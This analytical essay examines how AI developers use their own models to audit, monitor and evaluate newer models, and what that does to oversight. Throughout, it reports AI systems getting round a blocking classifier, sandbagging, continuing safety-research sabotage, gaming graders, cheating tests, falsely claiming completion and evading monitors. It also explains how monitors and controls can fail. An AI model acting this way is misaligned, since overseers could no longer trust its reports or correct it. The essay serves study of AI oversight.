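The automated audit has also become more prominent, and now supports the main claim Anthropic makes to the public about a new model's alignment. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), Anthropic's launch announcement of 22 September, describes the audit as the company's most comprehensive alignment test and reports that Opus 5.5 did better on it than any earlier model. Anthropic had extended its alignment testing to longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios modelled on real incidents. In the earlier audits of Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, Claude models led every session, and Mythos 5 was the judge for Opus 5.

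### Was Opus 4.6 "mostly evaluated by Claude"?

In February, thezvi wrote that Opus 4.6 was "built with and mostly evaluated by Claude". He has a point, because the model worked on its own test software, and automated audits covered thousands of transcripts, more than staff are likely to have read closely.

But much of the evidence in the card came from other sources. Ordinary code can check the answers to Terminal-Bench and many of the other benchmarks. Outside organisations ran some of the rest. Anthropic reported that the ARC Prize Foundation tested the model on abstract puzzles, Vals AI on financial research and Artificial Analysis on professional work. The UK's AI Security Institute, Apollo Research and Andon Labs tested its behaviour, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation examined its abilities in biology and hacking. Biologists also took part in uplift trials and in red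 teaming, in which experts try to get dangerous help from a model.

Anthropic also cited human evidence for its two threshold decisions. It based the decision about AI research on qualitative impressions and the survey of 16 employees, and the expert trial was central to the decision about biology. So thezvi is probably right about who did most of the reading, but his description doesn't fit the decisions that determined which safeguards the model needed.

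He also objected to the staff survey, commenting "Yikes", though he thought every other developer's system was worse. Claude may have influenced the human evidence too, because Anthropic had used Opus 4.6 to analyse results and didn't specify which ones.

Evidence from human studies may also become scarcer. In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic says it may skip expensive studies such as uplift trials for models that don't advance the frontier of capability, because the results are unlikely to change its assessment. Skipping them is sensible if the model really is weaker, but someone has to establish that first, and automated tests are the quickest way to do it. Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5 on the automated tests of biological and chemical skills, and slightly better on some. Anthropic needed additional evidence to conclude that Mythos 5 was still stronger.

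### When agents write the laboratory's code

Other developers also use AI to monitor AI. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* reports that OpenAI uses a frontier reasoning model to monitor about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, with reviews arriving about 30 minutes later. Anthropic monitors in layers, and people there review roughly thirty summaries a week. Both companies review a session after it has ended, so a change may already be in the codebase by the time a warning arrives.

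In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) examined how a developer could lose the ability to audit or reverse what its coding agents do, including changes to its evaluations. The four researchers, one at the University of Oxford, one at the non-profit SaferAI and two working independently, used methods from industries such as aviation and nuclear power to look for accidents that can happen even when every part works as intended.

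When an agent submits code, it includes an explanation of what the code does and why. Carlucci and colleagues found that human reviewers read this explanation before or alongside the code, and end up confirming the agent's stated intention instead of forming an independent view. This helps explain how staff might come to accept code they don't fully understand. Carlucci and colleagues don't attribute the effect to haste, and think it would affect careful reviewers too.

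They also describe a slower process. Agents add code, tests and documentation to the codebase, which later agents read for context and reviewers use to judge what looks normal. After some months, the tests reflect the agents' judgement of what needs testing. If the agents have a consistent blind spot, the tests that should reveal it will miss it too. This can happen without any model intending it or any single change looking wrong.

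Replacing the model leaves the monitors with settings suited to the old one until someone updates them, even though the new model may behave differently from its first day. Carlucci and colleagues also found important duties with no publicly named owner, including the assessment of catastrophic risk and the authority to pause a model. They accept that companies may have assigned these duties privately.

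These are well-argued possibilities, not a description of any laboratory. The researchers modelled a generic developer from public documents, and the method behind the code review findings was designed for people who can watch the work. They did not estimate how likely or severe any of the problems was. They also used language models to propose accident scenarios and suggest some of the patterns, and they warn that this may have skewed which ones they considered.

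Their method assumes that nothing in the system is trying to get around the controls. Anthropic has since reported a minor exception. An automated classifier that screens proposed code changes had wrongly blocked an early version of Opus 5. The model ran the classifier itself and kept dividing up the input until it could identify and work around what triggered the block.

### What would be left without Claude

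Anthropic's disclosures about Opus 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 add up to this division of labour:

| Stage | What AI systems did | What people did | What the accounts leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test software | Debugged and fixed it | Accepted changes, perhaps without fully understanding them | How many changes, to which tests, and how closely anyone read them |
| Training record | Summarised up to 1.5 million transcripts and read about 400 in full | Read summaries, some transcripts and "noteworthy" claims | How often a summary omits something important |
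| Staged scenarios | Led and scored up to 3,200 sessions | Wrote most of the scenarios | How many sessions a person read |
| Internal use | Monitored most traffic and flagged problems | Read roughly thirty summaries a week | What the monitors missed |
| Review of the draft | Compared it with internal discussion | Judged the criticisms | Which changes followed |
| Threshold decisions | Helped analyse test results | Took part in surveys and trials, and decided | How much each piece of evidence counted |

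We can see where Anthropic depends on this work, rather than merely relying on it, by supposing that it had to decide by the same date without any Claude model.

Losing Claude's review of the draft would make little difference, because colleagues already criticise these documents and Anthropic treats Claude's opinion as an extra. Anthropic would also lose Claude's ability to read most of the relevant Slack messages in minutes, which is useful, but no release decision requires it.

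Without Claude, engineers would have to repair the test software themselves. They know how, at least for now, but getting a single difficult test running could take one of them a week. Anthropic would have to run fewer tests or release later. Anthropic depends on Claude for these repairs mainly because of its schedule, and engineers can at least check them by running the software.

The conclusion about the AI research threshold would still be reasonably well supported, partly because of an outside check. METR (2026) tested Opus 5.5 on five tasks over ten business days to see whether the model would dramatically accelerate Anthropic's research, or whether AI had already done so during the model's development. Anthropic reported that external testing was consistent with its own conclusion. But METR did not try to verify compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds or to assess the model's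 alignment.

Without the automated pipeline, monitoring would shrink to whatever staff happened to notice and report. Even the thirty summaries a week would go, because the pipeline produces them. Anthropic could not make claims about rates, such as its finding that Opus 5 tried to get round restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs.

People could in principle run the staged scenarios, but it would be expensive. If one session took an hour to act out and score, which is probably optimistic, 3,200 sessions would take 80 people a week. Anthropic cautions that the scores are hard to interpret in absolute terms and are useful mainly for comparing models. Comparing Opus 5 with three earlier models would take those 80 people a month. The tests by outside groups would help, though they wouldn't provide the same comparison.

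Anthropic depends on Claude most heavily to review the training record. Reading 1.5 million transcripts at five minutes each would take 500 people about six weeks, and the company publishes a new card more often than that. No outside group has offered to read them, and a random sample can't rule out rare behaviour. After its review of Opus 5's training, Anthropic reported "no clear evidence of unexpected coherent goals". Without Claude, it could have made that claim only about the few hundred transcripts its own experts had read.

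## How the analyses can be wrong

Suppose an AI system summarized the transcript in which an early snapshot of Opus 4.8 tried to guess a root password, and the summary omitted the attempt. The system might have overlooked one command in a long session. It might have noticed the command but judged it a reasonable way to finish the task, as the snapshot apparently did. Or it might have omitted the attempt on purpose.

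An oversight, a blind spot and a deliberate omission can all leave the reader with the same summary, but they need different remedies. A careful second reading should correct an oversight. It helps much less with a blind spot that the analysing system shares with the assessed model, because a second reader from the same model family may also find the command reasonable. If the omission was deliberate, asking the system to look again is close to useless, and the developer needs evidence that is outside the system's influence.

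### Honest mistakes

AI agents can now do a lot of research without help, but they still make serious mistakes of judgement. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which agents were given the central questions of two papers. Researchers had submitted both papers to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but hadn't yet made them public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect changes in the data reaching a prediction model. The papers' original authors then graded the agents' work as if reviewing it for the conference.

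The agents in the main runs used Opus 4.8, the model Anthropic used to summarize Opus 5's training transcripts. Each had six days, $3,000 to spend on model use, and separate credits for experiments. They did all the engineering, surveyed the literature, repaired failing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. People stepped in mainly to patch the agent software, extend the deadline and ask for clearer prose. The original authors rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6.

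The agents started well, with hypotheses that resembled the authors' own early ideas, but dropped them after quick tests on small datasets that the agents had made up or picked by hand. In the project on changing data, the agent gave up on six approaches within fourteen hours, although it had 110 hours left. It then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this "a huge leap".

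Safety assessments often rely on the same kind of inference. When a developer concludes that a model lacks a dangerous ability or a hidden goal, the evidence is usually that several attempts to find one failed. Someone has to judge whether those attempts were good enough to find one, and the agents were bad at making that judgment.

The AI systems were rather better at criticism. Each agent could send its draft to an AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper, and in fifteen rounds of revision the reviewer never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the authors' objections, including that the failure of six statistics doesn't prove that every method would fail. But it listed the fatal problems alongside many minor ones, and mostly returned a "weak reject" where the authors saw no case for acceptance. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. An AI-written report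 can therefore include all the right caveats even when its experiments could never have answered the question.

Kirgis and colleagues also couldn't tell whether the AI reviewer was recognising bad work or would have rejected any paper, because both papers deserved rejection.

These failures don't look like attempts to mislead. The agents abandoned attractive claims in favour of dull negative results, and the researchers found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make a paper look stronger. In five cases, a helper agent invented or misreported a result. The agent in charge, which had been told to double-check its helpers, caught all five.

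AI systems can also misjudge the test software they repair. After some trial runs, Kirgis and colleagues asked Claude Fable 5 to improve the software that ran the agents. The model made sweeping changes based on a single run, and none of them seemed to fix the main problems. A developer that lets a model debug its evaluations could easily have the same problem, because software can run without errors and still be a poor test.

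Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The graders may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Some of the core research team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit, which the team disclosed as a possible bias. The team repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software and got similar failures, although this agent found and used a real-world dataset. Much of a safety assessment is also narrower than writing an original paper, so the results are most relevant to its open-ended parts, such as deciding what to test and what a negative result means.

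Human review isn't a very high standard to compare AI analyses against. Kirgis and colleagues cite two experiments in which NeurIPS had separate committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and repeating the review process would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. The fair comparison for an AI analysis is what the available staff would have produced by the same deadline, which may also have been poor.

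Some mistakes are much simpler, such as numbers that don't agree. For the Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic tested whether models mention important failures when they summarise coding sessions that went wrong. Opus 4.8 left out something important 3.7% of the time, against 27.6% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic calls this a fivefold drop, but it is more than sevenfold, so at least one of the three numbers is probably wrong. Mythos Preview reviewed this part of the draft card and didn't mention the error. However, staff hadn't asked it to look for small mistakes, and someone may have introduced this one after the review.

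### Blind spots shared with the assessed model

How much a second reviewer adds depends on how far its misses overlap with the first reviewer's. Suppose each misses 10% of a model's faults. If their misses are independent, both will miss 10% of 10%, or 1%. More generally, if *m* is the share of faults that each one misses, and *r* is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

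*m*² + *r* × *m*(1 − *m*).

With *m* at 0.1 and *r* at 0.5, this comes to 0.01 + 0.045, or 5.5%. In a model with 1,000 faults, the first reviewer would miss 100. An independent second reviewer would find 90 of those, while the correlated one would find 45 and leave 55. An independent second reviewer who missed half of all faults would leave 50.

The formula is hard to use in practice because it depends on an estimate of *r*. That estimate requires many faults that someone found by other means in work both reviewers had checked. Developers have plenty of known coding bugs, but few known cases of serious misalignment.

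The reviewers may also resemble the model they are reviewing, which makes their reviews less reliable. Suppose training has led a whole family of models to treat a certain shortcut as acceptable. The assessed model will take the shortcut, and a judge from the same family will tend to approve of it. The judge will therefore tend to miss more of this model's faults than of an unrelated model's, so a developer who measured the judge's error rate on unrelated models would underestimate its error rate on this one.

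*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) found that language models acting as judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. The paper measured how much models' mistakes overlap beyond what their accuracy alone would produce. This overlap tended to be larger among more capable models, so developers may get less from a second AI opinion as models improve.

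Anthropic has tested whether Claude favours work that it believes another Claude produced. It has good reason to check, because one of the two models that ran and scored the scenarios in the automated audit of Mythos Preview was Mythos Preview itself.

For the favouritism test, a small Claude model produced simulated work sessions, some of which included unacceptable actions, such as misleading the user. Anthropic asked the tested model to score the behaviour in each session from 0 to 10, sometimes telling it that Claude had produced the session and sometimes that another company's model had. Because all the sessions came from the same source, a difference in average scores between the two labels would reveal favouritism. Anthropic ran four versions of the test, varying whether it reminded the tested model that it was Claude and whether it let the model reason before answering.

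Some older and smaller models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, showed favouritism. Anthropic found a bias of less than 0.2 points in Opus 4.5 and 4.6. For an earlier version of Mythos Preview, the bias was less than 0.1 points, which Anthropic couldn't distinguish from zero. In the later card, Anthropic reported a bias of up to 0.4 points for Opus 4.7 and no measurable bias for Opus 4.8.

These numbers are small on a ten-point scale, which is decent evidence against a crude bias toward the Claude name. But an average can hide rare and serious leniency. If a judge gave a 10 instead of a 0 to one terrible session in every hundred, the judge's average score would rise by only 0.1.

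The test also measures only the effect of the label. Anthropic used sessions from a model it wasn't testing, so that no judge would score its own work. In a real audit, the judge reads the output of a closely related model and may recognise the style. Even a judge with no bias towards Claude may find the reasoning convincing because it would have reasoned the same way.

The gap matters because Anthropic used the favouritism result to defend another evaluation. Opus 4.7 had graded several models, using about 1,000 conversations from each, on how well they followed Claude's constitution, which describes the values Anthropic wants the model to have. Opus 4.8 came first, or statistically tied for first, on all 15 measures. Anthropic acknowledged that a model might score well because it reasons like its grader, but cited the favouritism test as a reason to think this hadn't made much difference.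 The LessWrong commentary on the card rightly objected that a test of the label can't show this, though that doesn't mean the scores are badly wrong.

The commentary also questioned the agreement between the audit's two investigator models. Anthropic reports that swapping one for the other never reversed a statistically significant difference between two assessed models. This is fairly weak agreement, since a difference could still be significant with one investigator but not with the other.

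An outside audit offers better evidence. The non-profit Meridian Labs and the UK's AI Security Institute ran a smaller set of 346 scenarios with three judges, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Opus 4.8 did better than the other publicly available models on nearly every measure. If its good results were due only to lenient Claude judges, the other two judges should have pulled its scores down. But the reported scores are averages of the three judges' ratings, so readers can't see how much the judges disagreed. Models from different companies can also make the same mistakes, if the pattern Goel and colleagues found holds for these judges.

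### Deliberate distortion

An AI system could also mislead its assessors on purpose. A model being assessed could sandbag to avoid extra safeguards. A system doing the analysis could *sabotage safety research* by deliberately doing the work badly or falsifying results while appearing to help. *Evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested, makes both easier to hide because the model can limit its bad behaviour to real use. But evaluation awareness isn't dishonest in itself, just as people who drive more carefully when they notice a police car usually aren't trying to deceive the police.

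Anthropic found no coherent hidden goal in Opus 4.8. Its tests for distortion, and those by outside groups, gave these results for the two models:

| Test | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts that an AI grader screened for sandbagging | 1,000 | 780 |
| Cases it flagged for a researcher to read | 20 | 5 |
| Cases the researcher considered related to sandbagging | 1 | 0 |
| Unprompted sabotage of safety research | none | none |
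| Continued sabotage that was already under way | 7% | 1% |
| Accuracy in telling real sessions from imitations | 79% | 79% |

In the single sandbagging case, Mythos Preview cheated on a task and then chose a less accurate answer so that its result would look less suspicious. Anthropic doesn't consider this a central example of sandbagging, because the model was apparently trying to hide its cheating and not its ability. But Anthropic was concerned, and hadn't seen the pattern in similar tests of earlier models. In four other cases, the model found a way to cheat, declined to use it on ethical grounds and accepted a lower score. A low score can therefore be a sign of honesty, and someone has to read the transcript to find out whether it is.

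Researchers read only the cases that a Claude model had flagged. For Mythos Preview, the grader was Claude Sonnet 4.6, a weaker model. It made at least one clear mistake, marking a submission as incomplete based on only part of a long transcript. A person could easily correct that false alarm, but if the grader had failed to flag a real case, nobody would have looked at it.

### Sabotage and who does the analysing

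The sabotage results matter most for models that later analyse other models. Outside testers put Mythos Preview in the role of a research agent at an AI company and gave it opportunities to compromise safety research. It never did so unprompted. The testers then gave it sessions in which an AI had already begun to compromise the research. An early version continued the sabotage in 12% of cases and a later version in 7%, compared with 3% for Opus 4.6.

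When models did carry on, the testers compared their visible reasoning with what they told the user. These differed in 65% of cases for Mythos Preview, compared with 5% for Opus 4.6 and 8% for Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic was disappointed by Mythos Preview's willingness to continue, but considers this a fairly narrow weakness. Anthropic may be right, since a model would rarely be halfway through an act of sabotage that it hadn't started. The testers said that the setting doesn't directly show how models behave in real use.

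Anthropic later used Mythos Preview to investigate Opus 4.8 and to review the draft of its safety findings. No published evidence suggests that Mythos Preview distorted the results of either task. But developers also need to assess the system that does the analysis, and if related models do much of that assessment, developers need to assess those models too, and so on.

### When the model can tell it is a test

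Another weakness of the sabotage tests is that models can often recognise them. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Opus 4.8, when asked, reliably told the evaluations apart from real use. It also distinguished real sessions from synthetic copies of the same tasks 79% of the time. Without being asked, the model mentioned that it might be in a test in 26.3% of the unprompted sabotage scenarios. Partly for this reason, the institute advised caution in interpreting the results.

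Anthropic got a similar result with its own audit. It asked Opus 4.8 to rate how likely each of a set of sessions was to be synthetic. The model easily separated fully simulated scenarios from real internal sessions, but had more trouble with scenarios that started from a real session and used working software. Anthropic called it concerning that the fully simulated scenarios were so easy to detect, because it had put more effort into making them realistic than most evaluations receive. It suspects that text written by language models contains subtle clues in style and plot that are hard to remove. If so, automation contributes to the problem, because the investigator models' writing helps the assessed model recognise the test.

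Whether a model recognises a test matters only if this changes what it does. To investigate, Anthropic recorded the model's internal activity on prompts that described a test and on matching prompts that didn't, and took the difference as a signature of evaluation awareness. Researchers then suppressed the signature while an earlier snapshot of Opus 4.8 went through 200 audit scenarios. The model behaved moderately worse. It more often cooperated with misuse, deceived users and left out important information.

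Some of this change was probably a side effect. As a control, the researchers suppressed patterns unrelated to testing, such as the difference between a train arriving and a train leaving. Behaviour got worse with these suppressed too, though generally by less, and suppressing any of the patterns degraded the quality of the model's output. Anthropic tentatively concludes that awareness of a test may make the model somewhat more honest and thorough. If so, the audit makes Opus 4.8 look slightly better than it is in ordinary use, though the experiment isn't precise enough to measure by how much.

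### Working for the grader

Anthropic found speculation about graders in roughly 0.1% of Opus 4.8's training episodes, which amounts to several hundred cases in the review. In one example, a user asked the model to schedule a lesson for a date that had already passed. Opus 4.8 considered whether the grader's clock might show an earlier date, although nobody had mentioned a grader. An ordinary assistant would instead have pointed out that the date had passed.

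Anthropic's decoding of the model's internal activity suggested attempts to exploit the grader in 0.5% of episodes, but it found thoughts about graders in general much more often. Anthropic sampled fifty points in each of tens of thousands of training episodes and had a Claude-based classifier read the decoded text. In around 5% of episodes, the classifier found such thoughts even though neither the prompt nor the model's visible text had mentioned the subject. Most of this may be harmless, since a model can think about its grader and still answer honestly. Anthropic isn't fully confident in the classifier, and thinks the 5% could be an underestimate because it sampled so little of each episode.

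Anthropic saw no clear cases of such open speculation in the final model, and its other tests showed less misbehaviour than in earlier models. The habit may have faded during training, or the model may have stopped writing such thoughts down. The internal measurements don't show which happened, because they average over this whole stage of training and may not describe the released version.

A model with a habit of trying to look successful to its grader could distort an assessment even if it has no hidden goal or wish to undermine safety, because it will tend to look good to an alignment judge as well. The habit would do more damage in a system that writes the analysis. That system's grader is effectively the person who reads the report, so it would tend to write what that person is likely to approve of.

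Sustained, deliberate deception would be harder, and current models don't seem very good at it. When Anthropic instructed models to complete a harmful side task without arousing a monitor's suspicion, Mythos Preview succeeded roughly 4–5% of the time and Opus 4.8 just over 1% when the monitor could read their reasoning. Opus 4.8's rate rose to 12% when the monitor couldn't. Anthropic is moderately confident that Mythos Preview couldn't have kept a secret goal hidden throughout its alignment assessment. It isn't more confident partly because a model could deliberately underperform on these tests too.

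## When it is reasonable to trust an analysis nobody can check

A developer that can't confirm an AI system's analysis may still have good reason to accept it. The argument for doing so has four premises:

1. The system is competent at the task.
2. It isn't trying to mislead anyone.
3. Its record on tasks that people can check is a good guide to its work on tasks they can't.
4. The alternative, a slower or weaker analysis by people, would be worse.

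Developers may one day make this argument formally in a *safety case*, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In *Safety Cases* (2024), Joshua Clymer and colleagues include deference among the arguments that a safety case could contain. The developer would treat a system as safe because credible AI advisers had judged it safe. This approach is attractive because the developer would only have to build advisers as competent and trustworthy as its own researchers, and could leave the hardest safety problems to them.

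Deference can also be partial, as Ryan Greenblatt explains in Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026). Under full deference, AI systems do virtually all the work of building and aligning their successors, and people could no longer contain them if they were misaligned. Under partial deference, people trust AI systems with some hard-to-check tasks but do other tasks themselves or keep some means of control. Anthropic's use of Claude to summarise training transcripts is partial deference, because people still decide what to release even though nobody can confirm most of the summaries.

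### Competence

Clymer and colleagues expected competence to be easy to establish. The advisers must be at least as competent and well informed as the people who would otherwise decide, and a developer can check this by watching them work. This seems right for technical work such as repairing a harness.

The advisers also need excellent judgement, which is harder to observe. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) calls a task crisp if experts can reliably agree on the right answer, as they can about a mathematical proof, and fuzzy if it has no clear criteria for success. People do some fuzzy tasks well, such as deciding whether a photo shows a bus. On others their judgement is systematically flawed, so their approval is poor evidence that an answer is right. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed in the luminiferous aether, a medium that supposedly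 carried light waves. If they had tested an adviser that denied the aether existed, they would probably have marked it wrong.

A safety assessment includes at least two tasks of this kind. Someone has to judge how much a test of honesty reveals about a model's honesty in real use, and someone has to combine many findings into one estimate of risk. The second task is easy to get badly wrong. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a model isn't *scheming*, which means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. If all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, together they are much weaker evidence than they seem.

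Suppose, for illustration, that ten studies rely on the same theory, and that each would always clear an innocent model and would clear a scheming one half the time. Someone who initially puts the chance of scheming at 5% and treats the studies as independent will lower it to about 0.005% after ten clean results. If there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is false, in which case all ten studies would clear a schemer every time, the right answer is about 0.5%, a hundred times higher. The clean results would not reveal whether the theory was false, even if every study was free of mistakes. A developer that asks an AI system for the final estimate needs the system to notice the shared theory and judge how likely that theory is to be false, and watching the system fix code provides little evidence that it can do this.

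### Honesty

Greenblatt sets aside poisoned training data, outsiders who hijack the AI, and models that behave differently when they notice a test. He also mostly assumes that someone has dealt with scheming separately, even though he thinks avoiding it is a large part of the difficulty. That is a sensible way to limit an essay, but a developer deciding whether to trust an analysis can't set the problem aside.

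Anthropic gave two reasons for not worrying much about Opus 4.6's work on its own evaluations. The company thought its standard training practices were unlikely to produce a model with dangerous, coherent goals, and it had found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6.

Opus 4.6 debugged test software and analysed results, so a hidden goal could have affected the evidence that was supposed to reveal it. Using the test results as a defence is therefore partly circular, because Anthropic has to assume that the model helped honestly, which is what the results were supposed to support.

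How serious this is depends on which evidence the model could have influenced. Anthropic's warning was about the software that measures *capabilities*, and the company didn't say whether Opus 4.6 had also worked on the tests for hidden goals. If it hadn't, much of the circularity disappears. Exploiting the opportunity would also have been difficult, because the model would have had to recognise which code mattered and alter it in its own favour across many separate sessions without an engineer noticing. When Anthropic tested later models on hiding a side task from a monitor, they mostly failed, though a model could have failed on purpose.

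The reasons for trusting a model's analysis of itself are circular unless they include evidence the model had no chance to shape. Outside groups that tested Opus 4.6's behaviour with their own software supplied some of this evidence, as did staff who used the model and reported what it did. Anthropic could get more by having people write and run a few of the most important tests without Claude's help. Having another Claude model review the work is less useful, because Anthropic trusts that model for the same kind of reasons. None of this helps if the model behaves well only because it has recognised a test.

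Anthropic's argument from its training practices avoids the circularity because it doesn't depend on any test that Opus 4.6 helped with. But the company offered no support for it in the disclosure. Presumably it was generalising from earlier models trained in similar ways, and it knows about their goals mainly from similar tests. Bowkis and colleagues provide modest support, writing that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch because the models state their intentions in their visible reasoning or do something obviously deceptive. That is reassuring about clumsy models, but the misalignment people have caught would look easy to catch even if they had missed subtler cases.

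### What a clean report is worth

Another objection applies even if the assessed model did no work on the tests. If the model were misaligned and good at hiding it, the developer might have published much the same system card.

This is a question about likelihoods. A clean report lowers the probability of concealed misalignment only to the extent that a concealing model is less likely than an aligned one to get such a report. Suppose that before testing there is a 5% chance that the model is concealing something. An aligned model gets a clean report 95% of the time, and a concealing one gets a clean report 90% of the time. The probability of concealment after a clean report is then

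(0.05 × 0.90) ÷ (0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.95) = 0.045 ÷ 0.9475,

or about 4.7%. The whole assessment has lowered the risk by about a quarter of a percentage point.

Better tests change this considerably:

| Share of concealing models that the tests expose | Chance of concealment after a clean report | Chance of concealment after a bad report |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.7% | 9.5% |
| 50% | 2.7% | 34% |
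| 90% | 0.6% | 49% |

To lower the probability that a model is concealing something from 5% to below 1%, the tests would have to expose about 82% of concealing models. Nobody knows the real share for any developer's tests, because nobody has a collection of naturally misaligned models to try them on. Testing early snapshots should raise that share, since a model that is still learning to hide something is more likely to reveal it by mistake. Letting the assessed model repair the tests probably lowers it.

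In this calculation, Anthropic's confidence in its training practices determines the starting estimate, and its failure to find hidden goals can only adjust that estimate. If the tests are weak or the model could influence them, the final estimate is close to what Anthropic believed before it ran them. Its defence of the Opus 4.6 practice therefore depends mostly on its claim about training, the one it argued for least.

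A clean report may still be worth having, because the same tests could have produced a bad one. If the tests expose half of concealing models, a bad report would raise a 5% probability of concealment to about 34%, which most developers would presumably want to know before a release. But a reader told only that the tests found nothing should ask how often they would have found a problem if there had been one.

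### From tasks people can check to tasks they can't

The best evidence of a good track record is *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026). Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave AI agents running on Opus 4.8 ten alignment failures to fix, including deception, compliance with jailbreaks and *sycophancy* (caving in to a user's beliefs). Chen and colleagues did the work in a fellowship programme at Anthropic.

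Five agents worked in parallel on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier research, propose a training method and write a short paper about it before seeing any results. It then trained a small open model for about half an hour and sent it to a separate evaluator. A monitor, also running on Opus 4.8, read the code and rejected any method that used test data or copied a stronger model's behaviour.

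For each benchmark, the evaluator calculated how much of the available improvement the method had achieved:

(new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score).

A model that goes from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half the gap to a perfect score of 1. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of this fraction across three to five benchmarks. The mean is zero if even one benchmark score fails to improve, so an agent couldn't succeed by doing very well on just one. The evaluator also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

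The agents improved the scores for all ten failures. Their top methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the methods chosen for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. In staged conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the trained models did better than the untrained ones in almost every comparison. Wen, Qiu and colleagues had already reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that agents outperformed human researchers on another open problem, training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision.

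Chen and colleagues paid 28 experienced safety researchers to spend up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the ten failures. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that on deception, the automated method closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers closed 20%.

The comparison favored the agents, though. The researchers submitted an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing its score, whereas the winning automated method was the best of roughly 150. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and preserved the model's abilities, so the agents had little to beat. Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct comparison, but they think it shows that agents can find promising methods at a scale people can't match. That conclusion seems fair.

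The more important limitation is that someone else had already decided what counted as success. Chen and colleagues chose these tasks because a benchmark could show whether a fix had worked, without relying on a person's fallible judgement. The agents never had to judge whether a deception benchmark measures deception, whether the list of ten failures left something out, or whether a trained model was safe to release. In a safety assessment, people most need help with those judgements and can least easily check them. The study also found that when agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise, which is a reason not to trust a single measure.

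We can compare this with the trial by Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, where agents running on the same model had no benchmark score to improve and the original authors rejected both of the agents' papers. The two studies used different software and topics, so this isn't a clean experiment. Still, it is the most direct evidence available on whether Opus 4.8's record carries over, and it suggests that it does so only to a limited extent.

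Bowkis and colleagues explain why a good track record might not justify trusting such an analysis, even if no model is scheming. Developers train models partly on human approval, which tends to remove the mistakes people notice and leave the ones they don't. A good record may therefore mean that the remaining mistakes are hard to see. Some may also be mistakes a person would never think to look for. For example, an agent writing a test might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it.

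They also report that bad behaviour seems to get worse as tasks get harder. On impossible coding tasks, Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. A model that cheats or falsely claims success when it can't complete a task may also make up an answer to a question it has no way to answer. These examples are a reason to doubt that a system's error rate on easy questions will hold for difficult ones. They don't establish how often AI-written safety research is wrong, and Bowkis and colleagues accept that human research contains undetected errors too.

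Developers could test how well an AI system's record on work people can check carries over to work they can't. Greenblatt suggests giving AI systems research problems that people have already solved, while keeping the solutions out of the training data. He mentions string theory, where experts have decades of work to compare against, and unpublished research by two organisations that study AI risk. A developer could also deliberately train a model with poor supervision and then grade its work with much better supervision. If the work is far worse than the original supervisors believed, the model the developer actually relies on may also be failing in ways its supervisors can't see.

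These experiments would be much more useful than another high benchmark score. But as Bowkis and colleagues point out, nobody can directly measure how well a skill carries over to a task that nobody can grade, such as deciding whether a particular model has a hidden goal. The developer has to extrapolate from tasks that can be graded, and the best it can do is keep the gap between those tasks and the ungradable one small.

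One way to do this is to start with research that is easier to evaluate. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith is most optimistic about automating work that people can judge through experiments or formal methods. He proposes having AI systems do a huge amount of this work and using the results to help automate the rest safely. The work by Chen and colleagues fits the first half of this plan well, but the second half is unproven. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of the essay argues that AI capabilities may be easier to automate than alignment, because revenue and other objective measures show whether capabilities have improved, while only fallible people can judge alignment. Developers can also usually try again after a failed attempt to improve capabilities.

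### Trusting one model to vouch for the next

Developers may also have to extend their trust in AI analysis from one model to the next. Bowkis and colleagues describe a common plan in which each generation of AI helps to show that the next one isn't scheming. The first generation has to be trustworthy already, and the hope is that each step is small enough for the current models to manage. Anthropic does something similar on a small scale, having used Opus 4.7 to summarise the training of Opus 4.8, and then Opus 4.8 to summarise the training of Opus 5.

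If mistakes accumulate, the plan fails quite quickly. With a 98% chance of getting each step right, the chance of getting ten in a row right is about 82%. Greenblatt hopes mistakes will shrink instead. He describes a "Basin of Good Deference", a starting point where AI systems are aligned and wise enough to make their successors more so. The first systems wouldn't have to be perfect because later ones would correct their faults.

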